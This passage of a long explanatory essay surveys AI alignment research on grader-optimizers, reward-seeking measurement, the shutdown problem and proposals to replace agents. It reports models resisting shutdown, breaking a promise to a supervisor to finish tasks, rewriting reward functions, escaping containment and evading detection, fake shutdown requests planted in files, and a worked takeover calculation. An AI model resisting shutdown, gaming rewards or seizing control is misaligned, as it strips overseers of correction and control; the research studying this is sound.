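One commenter objected that Turner seemed to be avoiding the problem. If planning is an effective part of intelligence, people will build planners unless someone persuades them not to, and agents may learn to plan without anyone designing them to, so someone would still have to make planning safe. Turner replied that he has nothing against planning. He objects to making the agent want a grader's output when it could want diamonds, because that creates the extra problem of securing the grader. His reply answers the charge that he would give up planning, but it doesn't help with planners that other people build.

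Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought the argument worked only against simple graders that nobody updates and that face a huge space of strange plans. A grader that compared a plan with a billion patterns and averaged the results would survive the loss of a few patterns, much as the candy habits do. After the two talked, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and added a definition under which an agent is a grader-optimizer only if it mainly or solely optimizes the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun doesn't qualify.

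The definition makes the argument more accurate, but the argument then rules out fewer designs. The definition excludes many systems that generate a few candidates and pick the best-rated one, unless the process that generates the candidates also optimizes for the grader's ratings.

Wei Dai argued here too, as in the exchange with Shah, that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose a fair competition with one that does. Turner thinks the reverse is true, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort protecting its evaluations from its own search. This is a good reply about agents that search all plans, which no real system can do, but it is weaker against a competitor that searches somewhat more widely and accepts somewhat more risk.

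Dai also doubted that value-holding agents are safe from their own search. Humans are such agents, and they fall for scams and invent cults and destructive ideologies, often while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to do as much thinking as that society and could run into as many dangerous ideas. Turner answered that in most such cases other people are optimizing ideas to win followers, but he conceded that religions were evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had assumed. His comparison still holds, since stumbling on a bad idea is better than looking for one, but there is less reason to think value-holding agents are safe enough.

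### Where the good values come from

Shah objects that Turner compares a grader with flaws to an agent whose values are already right. Nearly all the proposals Shah considers promising use people as a source of information about what is good, and in any of these the transfer can go wrong. The mother might have produced a boy who values difficult work, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. A trainer might mistakenly reward an agent for pictures of diamonds. Or the trainer might reward it for thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, which lead to diamonds during training, and the agent might cover the universe with clear quartz years later.

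The agent's wish to avoid its own errors doesn't help here, because the agent doesn't consider the quartz an error. Byrnes similarly argued that an agent that wants "diamonds" as it understands them may exploit the difference between its concept and the programmer's, and that this conflict disappears only if one ignores the programmer.

A commenter who defended Turner replied that both designs can fail in training, but that a grader-optimizer also wants to manipulate its grader even if training goes exactly as intended. Shah answered that if everything goes as intended, the grader is perfect and nobody can manipulate it. He argued that the size of the errors matters, not the number of kinds, and said he would be happy with an AI optimizing his own judgment of what is good if his directly held goals were the only source of error. He asked for a story in which a grader-optimizer fails and a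 value-holding agent doesn't fail in a parallel way.

To make a grader-optimizer safe, designers need a grader that is right about every plan the agent might find, including plans that nobody will ever carry out. Training a value-holding agent demands much less of the grader, which has to reward the right behavior only in situations that actually come up. But designers also need the resulting values to extend to new situations as intended, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Turner suggests producing his diamond-maker by rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds, and he acknowledges that this leaves open questions.

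Shah and Turner also disagree about what follows for research. Shah would keep working on amplification, debate (in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge) and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. All of these could help people instill the right values and notice wrong ones. He expects that even if developers use these methods, most AI systems in the near to medium term will hold goals directly. Turner replied that it would be "quite stunning" if such a large change of view left the best allocation of research unchanged. He wanted less effort on graders that nobody can exploit and more on how each reward changes a network. Better graders are useful for training on both views, so the practical disagreement is about how secure they have to be.

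### Whether trained models pursue the grade

It is hard to tell whether training has produced an agent that seeks high ratings or one that values what the ratings are meant to measure, because both can earn the same ratings. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers a model that writes an answer and then grades it between 0 and 1, with its own grade as the reward. A grade of 1 always earns more reward than an honest grade for an imperfect answer, and grades rose in the experiments, as this predicts. But training would strengthen the habit of giving high grades even in a model that had no concept of reward, so high grades alone are poor evidence that a model seeks them.

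Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, get around this by changing what a model believes. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of Python code while users or the company's leadership prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If both copies write code in the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The documents need to describe this conflict because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that users prefer the same style.

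A test of the method used three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other evaluations, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training for OpenAI's o3 model. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, while their choices between the other parties changed much less. The trend was strong on some evaluations and mixed on others.

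Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then giving it a task it needed the tool to finish. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's honesty in the second case wasn't much like that of the boy who cares about behaving well, because it depended heavily on what the model had learned about the grader and the leadership.

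This is evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model toward pursuing the grade, at least in the tasks tested. It doesn't show that the model values approval for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior, even if it seeks approval only to protect another goal. The results also come from unfinished models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as this kind of training progressed. In samples of recent use, though, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports confirmed cases in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

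Turner's own standard is stricter. In 2025 he described a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its work doesn't meet this description, because it completes the task. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model had opportunities to rewrite its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He still predicted that standard training wouldn't produce a system that tries to control the reward signal itself. But he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. The trash robot had learned to care about trash before it understood the button, but training can strengthen a language model's thoughts about reward from the start.

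People who study these models disagree about how to describe them. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus seems to obey "an overpowering urge" rather than pursue a goal such as fooling a judge, because it is nearly impossible to get the model to act on what such a goal would imply. A researcher who worked on the o3 experiments cited them in reply. They are better evidence about o3 than about Claude, since different training could produce urges in one model and something closer to a goal in another.

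Developers usually correct a wrong goal by training on cases where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behavior. Højmark and colleagues conclude that this fails for a model that correctly predicts its grader. The model earns full reward in those cases too, so training has nothing to penalize. This matters for Turner's alternative, because developers who want a model that values the task itself need evidence besides its grades, such as tests that change its beliefs or measurements of its internals. Anthropic has taken a step toward measuring internals with its model Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

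## Theorems about agents that resist shutdown

Developers who can't tell what a model values may still hope to switch it off if it misbehaves. But almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay on, because it can't finish its work once it is off. The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that does useful work without resisting shutdown. Several theorems suggest that ordinary goal-directed agents will resist, and researchers have since examined the theorems' assumptions to find one to drop.

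Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out the problem in 2015 in a paper titled *Corrigibility*. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, condenses it into five criteria:

- The agent shuts down when people ask it to.
- It doesn't stop them from asking.
- It doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown.
- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown requests.
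- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An agent that did nothing would meet the first four, so the difficulty is combining them with the fifth. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley argues that to deprive an agent of the means to resist, developers would have to withhold web access, text channels and robot limbs, which are much of what makes it useful. He therefore looks for preferences that leave the agent with no motive to resist.

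### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Armstrong had proposed an early fix in 2010. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 4 if someone presses its off button. It gains 6 by blocking the button. Armstrong would add a correction to its utility function that gives it exactly 6 more when it shuts down. If the expected utility of working rises to 12, the correction rises to 8, so the robot never gains by blocking the button or by pressing it.

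But the press now makes no difference to the robot's score, so the robot plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If the cable to the button frays, the robot has no reason to spend even a minute fixing it. It will also start a project that won't produce any benefit for a year, even when it is almost certain to be shut down next week. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) raises both problems and adds that the proposal specifies a utility function but no way to train an agent to have it. According to Nayebi, adjusting the score in this way also fails to make the agent honest or to ensure that the agents it builds will shut down.

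### Thornley's theorem

In 2024 Thornley published a theorem about agents that can influence their own off button. Such an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. The theorem makes six assumptions about it, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
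2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It likes a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
4. Moving probability between prospects it likes equally makes no difference to it.
5. It plans by predicting what it will choose at the next step and working backward.
6. It doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterward.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button is not pressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 9, and the chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 9.5, trying to prevent the press 9.9, and trying to cause it 9.1.

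The theorem doesn't cover an agent with no preference either way. An agent with complete preferences lacks a preference only when the two prospects are exactly equally good, and the smallest improvement to either breaks the tie. Armstrong's payments were meant to maintain that tie. Thornley instead gives up completeness, because an agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference after one option improves slightly, just as an extra dollar doesn't sway the person torn between the egg and the album.

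### Comparing only histories of equal length

He gives up only part of it. In his proposal, the agent has preferences only between histories in which it shuts down after the same length of time. For example, an agent that wants paperclips prefers a two-step history with five paperclips to a two-step history with four. But it has no preference between any two-step history and any three-step history, however many paperclips each contains.

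Thornley argues that his agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, even though he defines an agent that lacks a preference between two options as one that picks between them at random. He says a competent agent never regards any length of time before shutdown as impossible. Resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every length, and resisting only changes the odds.

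What matters, then, is whether the agent would pay to change the odds. Thornley compares it to someone at an ice cream shop who lets a wheel pick the flavor because they have no preference among the flavors. They won't slip the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. In his numerical example, resisting costs a paperclip at the first step but makes a second step much more likely:

| | Chance of one step | Paperclips in that case | Chance of two steps | Paperclips in that case | Expected paperclips |
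|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at both lengths. He proves that the agent never resists when some way of allowing shutdown is better at one length and at least as good at all the others. He thinks this condition nearly always holds, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

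An agent with these preferences might still block the off button as a side effect, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of it because that is the most convenient site. Developers can guard against this by having several buttons. The agent might also build helpers that resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, since copying is easy, and the copies wouldn't resist. But the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* includes a concession, in reply to a question about such helpers, that the preferences alone provide no guarantee against them.

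A stranger exception arises when the agent can act before learning whether more work will be profitable. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether a third day of work earns $3 or nothing. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that prevents shutdown only if the third day will earn $3. In Thornley's numbers, this raises the share of profitable outcomes among three-day histories from 17% to 44%, so the agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1. Thornley expects such arrangements to cost enough in practice to deter the agent, and the cheapest ones to be easy for people to notice.

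With some further conditions, the agent adds up the utility it expects at each length and ignores how likely each length is. It acts like someone who is certain they can't affect when they will die, but who can still save for retirement. Developers can also choose what fixed chance of shutdown it plans for, so it needn't take on overlong projects as Armstrong's robot does. Since every realistic option leaves some chance of every length, the agent can rank all the options it meets. The incomplete preferences matter mainly in training, because in use the agent is again a maximizer, except that it ignores the odds of shutdown.

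### Training the preference

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward for training such agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied it to neural networks that collect coins in small grid mazes. In its example maze, the agent can make two moves before it shuts down, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets one more move, enough to reach a coin worth 4.

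The agent plays the same maze 32 times without remembering which lengths it chose before. The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, i is the number of the run, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length. A perfect short run and a perfect long run therefore both give c/m = 1. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9. Suppose an agent chose the short length in its first two runs. On the third, it gets a reward of 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9 for another perfect short run, or 0.9^(0 − 1), about 1.11, for a perfect long run. An agent with a memory would alternate between the lengths, but Thornley and colleagues proved that an agent without one does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then playing that length as well as possible.

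Each half of this behavior has its own measure. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose, averaged over its choices.

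Usefulness here differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. In the example maze, a perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects coins worth 3 on average. An agent that always presses it collects coins worth 4, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected value of the coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning. They avoid that measure because an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer runs, the preference they want to remove.

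The researchers trained networks with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 mazes with new designs. The two kinds of network scored 0.74 and 0.75 on Usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on Neutrality. Their Usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of networks rewarded simply for coins. The coin-rewarded networks had done better on the training mazes, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random keeps a network from memorizing the mazes it trains on.

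A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* includes a more demanding test, with the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers first trained the models to pick at random between the best short option and the best long one. They then gave them 500 new problems in which a model could give up some of its score to make a later shutdown more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. This training included no choices between gambles, so the models had generalized in the direction that Thornley's theory predicts. The generalization was incomplete, since the theory requires a probability of zero. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, although under the theory it should influence its shutdown in those cases.

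### One reward or five

Nayebi starts from a different impossibility theorem, about agents that maximize a single stream of rewards added up over time. The theorem assumes that the agent can switch itself off, after which it gets zero reward forever. It also assumes that the agent can tamper with its reward, which fixes all later rewards at more than twice the normal maximum, and that some states people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward because the reward is only a proxy.

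Suppose normal rewards never exceed 1 and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. Normal work is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Switching off is worth 0, while tampering leads to rewards worth more than 18, so the agent tampers. Even if it couldn't tamper, it would rather remain in a catastrophe than switch off. Nayebi concludes that no single summed reward can meet all five criteria across environments of this kind.

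The tampering step assumes that the agent wants whatever reward it will receive after tampering. Turner's trash-collecting robot doesn't fit this assumption. It won't press its own reward button because that would leave trash on the floor. The step about catastrophes requires only an error in the proxy.

Nayebi's replacement scores five things separately, in strict order of priority: waiting for a human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task. He enforces the order with weights. Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, so with a weight of 10, waiting gains 20 points over acting. Waiting leaves the off switch as it is, so acting can't gain anything there. The other three can shift the total by at most 19 points (12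 for truthfulness, 5 for side effects and 2 for the task), so the agent always waits.

Nayebi still uses a single weighted sum, but he adds terms for obedience and honesty and gives them weights so large that no task can outweigh them. Benavoli and colleagues had a similar idea, with a robot that ranks obedience absolutely above its task.

In "Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents", Aran Nayebi gives an agent separate scores for deferring to the human, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, minimizing side effects and doing its task. He proves that in a single round of a game between the agent and a human with an off switch, every optimal policy puts the first four ahead of the task. If developers train the five scores instead of specifying them by hand, the chance of a violation stays below a bound that grows with the training error. He extends a bound of this kind to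 many rounds and to agents that build other agents.

These guarantees require accurate scores. In the single-round version, the learned total must be close to the true one for every possible course of events. Cross and colleagues constructed ratings that were right almost everywhere but had one disastrous spike, and these would fail that condition while passing most tests. Obedience also doesn't guarantee good results. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

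### What happens when people ask

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he doubts that they help to show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would resist shutdown. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. His dog, for example, would rather eat something foul it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to.

A request could change this in two ways. It is evidence that staying on would turn out badly, so an agent that cares about the outcome may now expect shutdown to be better. And an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to blocking the button after they have asked it not to, and this lack of indifference violates the sixth assumption. An argument from the theorem to catastrophe would have to show that the agent will badly misunderstand what people want or mostly not care, even when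 they are emphatic. Thorstad thinks this is a much stronger claim than that agents won't always do what people want. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but is no threat to his life.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. As he describes it, they assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that gives the best performance in training. If one of these functions favors shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that makes a patient agent stay on. If there are many such states, the functions that favor staying on far outnumber those that favor shutdown. But the assumption means that training has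 no influence on how the agent behaves in situations it didn't include. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

This is a strong objection to that assumption, because today's models do generalize. The objection to Thornley's theorem depends on further conditions. For a request to work in the first way, the agent must treat the request as good evidence about something it cares about. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI and a human who want the same thing but know different things. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer less, so even an agent that shares the human's goals won't always defer to a request.

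Thornley also designed the preferences he proposes as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals. He only needs to show that some agents, not necessarily most, might ignore an emphatic request, and that the failsafe's drawbacks are small enough to make it worth having.

### The safety tax

Thorstad thinks neutrality carries a high safety tax, which is the performance that developers give up in exchange for a safety property. In his example, an agent collects coins in a maze, and a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet still has perfect Usefulness. Adding more coins that only a five-step run can reach makes the loss arbitrarily large.

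With two lengths, the neutral agent still collects at least half of what the ordinary agent does. With ten lengths, and nearly all the coins requiring the longest run, it would collect about a tenth. Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who notes that he will wish he hadn't paid whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley answered a similar comparison before Thorstad wrote. The dodger makes a mistake because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long history over a short one, so it has made no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's rationality, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the coins.

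A better reply is that agents would choose randomly between shorter and longer runs only in simple mazes. In the wider world, Thornley's agent adds up the utilities it would get at each possible length. Offered $1 now or $3 a step later, it compares 1 + 1 with 0 + 3, because it would get the $1 whether shutdown came early or late but the $3 only if shutdown came late. It therefore waits for the $3. This lets it make long-term investments, but it still ignores the value of running longer. In another example, the agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it will make a further $100 if it is still running afterward. Stealing leads to shutdown 99% of the time and honest work 1% of the time. The expected total is about $3 for stealing and $100 for working, but the agent steals because that gets it $1 more whether or not it is shut down.

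Thornley accepts this drawback. He proposes shutting the agent down, retraining it to dislike stealing, and doing the same for whatever it does wrong next. The programmers in Arbital's heroin story also patch their AI this way, but it eventually stops them from editing it. If Thornley's agent keeps the preferences he proposes, developers can keep patching it. Each patch still comes after some harm, so this is reassuring only if no single mistake is disastrous.

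The later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that neutral agents in the mazes learned about as quickly as ordinary ones, so making agents neutral adds little to training. It also reports that nobody has yet tested how useful they are in the ordinary sense. Nayebi's agent has a different disadvantage, because it waits for a human in every round of his game. How large a disadvantage is worth accepting depends partly on how often agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

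### Experiments with language models

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

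Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Telling it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what to do. When they told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model. A model that wanted to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that, so this result supports the confusion explanation, at least for these models on this task. Thorstad adds that no one in the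 original experiment would have been harmed if a model had stayed on.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, October 2026) reports a much broader test. The researchers took recorded sessions of AI agents doing programming work, cut each off at some point, inserted one of six shutdown requests and recorded the reply. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Combining seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six requests and ten insertion points gave 63,000 tests.

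Models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in sessions recorded with real developers. The researchers also ran smaller tests without signatures. In some of these, they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent would read, where the right response was to carry on. On Terminal-Bench 2, the results were:

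| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a request, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

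Much of the apparent resistance is therefore caution about who is asking. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned shutdown requests but no signed ones. Gemini almost always stopped for its operator, but it also obeyed about four in five fake requests. An agent that obeys every shutdown request is easy to sabotage, and the five criteria don't cover this problem.

Caution doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in these sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. When warned that it had nearly exhausted its budget and must stop at once, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

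These results support Thorstad's view that clear and credible requests usually work on current models. They are weaker evidence about Thornley's theorem, which concerns what an agent does to the button before anyone presses it. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a request would count as fully compliant in these tests. The agents were also pursuing only their assigned tasks, and a model with a bad goal from training might resist more. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism where agents can tamper with it, and testing models deliberately trained to misbehave.

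## Proposals to replace or forbid goal-directed agents

Thornley and Nayebi would still build agents but try to change what they prefer. Other researchers would rather not build capable agents at all, and have proposed several alternatives since 2012. The early proposals relied on developers to choose the safer design, but some later ones would have governments forbid the dangerous one.

### Tools that suggest, people who act

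In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that its researchers neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Both work out which action would score best by some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows its user the calculation and lets the user decide. Google Maps finds the fastest route but doesn't drive the car, so a driver who sees that the route crosses a flooded street can take another. Karnofsky thought far more capable systems could work this way too, and that anyone who later wanted to build an agent would have powerful tools to help judge the risks.

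In his reply, Yudkowsky argued that route planning is an unusually easy case. People can say exactly what makes a route good, and they can check a line on a map. A plan to cure a disease might have far more consequences than anyone could read, so the tool has to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it needs to know which consequences people care about, and nobody can write that down. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool of this power would need as much safety work as an agent.

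The reply is strongest for plans that people can't understand. If a tool version of the cauldron robot recommends building a crew of helpers that never stop pouring, the user can refuse.

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern made a different objection, that people will turn tools into agents. One reason is that agents are faster. An agent that takes 200 steps at three seconds each finishes a programming job in ten minutes, but the same job takes three and a half hours if a person spends a minute approving each step. The other reason is that acting makes a system smarter. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question will learn more from the same resources than one that only receives what people give it.

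Events have mostly supported Gwern's argument. Language models began as predictors of text, and for a few years people mainly used them to answer questions. Developers have since connected them to web browsers and command lines and let them work for hours. Tools did come first, as Karnofsky had hoped, but developers turned them into agents before anyone had settled how to make agents safe.

### Many bounded services

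Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a larger version of the same idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design chips, and others would develop new services. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including AI research, although none would have a long-term goal about the world. For a risky decision, one service could propose plans, others with no shared memory could look for faults in them, and people could choose between the plans.

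Drexler argued that high capability doesn't require agents. He allowed that people might still build them, but argued that a world already full of advanced services could better deal with any that appeared.

His proposal works best for jobs that divide into pieces. A person or a system still has to decide what the pieces are, notice when they don't fit together, and change the plan. A service whose task is "run this company profitably for the next ten years" is effectively an agent, while one whose task is "translate this contract" is not, mainly because the first task requires the system to look much further ahead.

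### Agents that nobody can safely test

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposes a law based on that feature. The paper discusses long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect each plan to serve a goal over a long period. The main example is a system that developers train by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over a long time.

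People control the reward, and sooner or later they will withhold some of it. A capable agent could then get more by taking control of the reward and keeping people from interfering. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 a day, while a takeover would succeed but earn nothing for the first 30 days and 1 a day after that. Over a week, honest work earns 5.6 and the takeover earns nothing. Over a year, honest work earns 292 and the takeover earns 335. In this example, the agent has a reason to take control only if it looks more than 150 days ahead.

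Cohen and his coauthors don't think testing can safely and reliably show whether a sufficiently capable agent would seize control if it could. Testers would have to give the agent an opportunity to do so. A real opportunity would make the test itself dangerous, but the agent may notice a fake one and behave well, so passing the test is weak evidence of how it would act later. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Because regulators couldn't wait for a test to reveal the danger, they would estimate what resources it takes to build such an agent and strictly control those resources.

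The argument from reward assumes that the agent wants reward, which Turner disputes for many training methods. But the coauthors extend it to all long-term planners, since people can interfere with almost any long-term goal. Their argument about testing applies to tests that observe only behavior. Tests that change a model's beliefs or examine its internals, such as those on o3 and Claude, could make a pass more informative, though nobody knows how well they would work on an agent that understood the tests.

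Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in the months before September 2026 in which agents were caught escaping their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and trying to evade detection. These incidents support the claim that capable agents will work against human control, but they can't show how many agents would go unnoticed if they were better at hiding.

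### A predictor without goals

Two of the five then worked on something to build instead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and doesn't try to change it. They argue from the precautionary principle. Nobody can say how likely a catastrophe from superhuman agents is, but it could be extremely severe, so they want research to move to a design that keeps most of the benefits. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

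LawZero divides agency into affordances (the actions a system can take), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. It plans to limit a system's actions and goals while increasing its intelligence.

The design in the 2025 paper has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It gives weight to every plausible theory:

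P(answer) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose an AI agent in a hospital proposes restarting a server, and the Scientist AI has to estimate the risk to patients. It assigns an 80% probability to the theory that a backup server is running, in which case the chance of harm is 1%, and a 20% probability to the theory that the backup has failed, in which case the chance is 60%. The estimated risk is therefore 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%. A system that considered only the most likely theory would have estimated 1%. If the hospital tolerates a risk of at most 5%, the Scientist AI blocks the restart.

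Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for their predictor. It could serve as a guardrail that checks what other systems are about to do, help scientists, and help researchers find a safe way to build superintelligence. They argue that its probabilities are enough to design good experiments. If two theories of a disease predict different results for one experiment and the same result for another, those probabilities show that the first experiment is the one worth running.

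Bengio and colleagues also describe milder ways to limit agents, such as restricting what they know, what they can do and how far ahead they plan. One reason they propose the guardrail is that they don't expect everyone to stop building agents.

### How agency could return

A language model might pick up unwanted goals from the people whose text it imitates, or from training on users' approval. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the possible result implicit agency. It may show up as flattery or, in more serious cases, as deception or resistance to shutdown. The July 2026 announcement summarizes a mathematical safety case, an argument from stated assumptions that training is extremely unlikely to turn the predictor into a dangerous agent. The argument relies on two features of the training.

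One proposal is for an AI system to separate a claim from the fact that somebody made it. If a patient's file records that he said he doesn't drink, the system learns that he said so. It then considers possible explanations, such as that he doesn't drink or that he was embarrassed to admit he does. This lets the system learn from human writing without imitating the people who wrote it.

The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for what its answers bring about. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail and the forecast look accurate. Training the system on such results would reinforce forecasts that cause the events they predict, so LawZero excludes this feedback. The 2025 paper adds that people can ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist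 or has no influence. That keeps the forecast's own effects out of the prediction, but a forecast that is accurate for that world may be wrong for the real one, where depositors read it.

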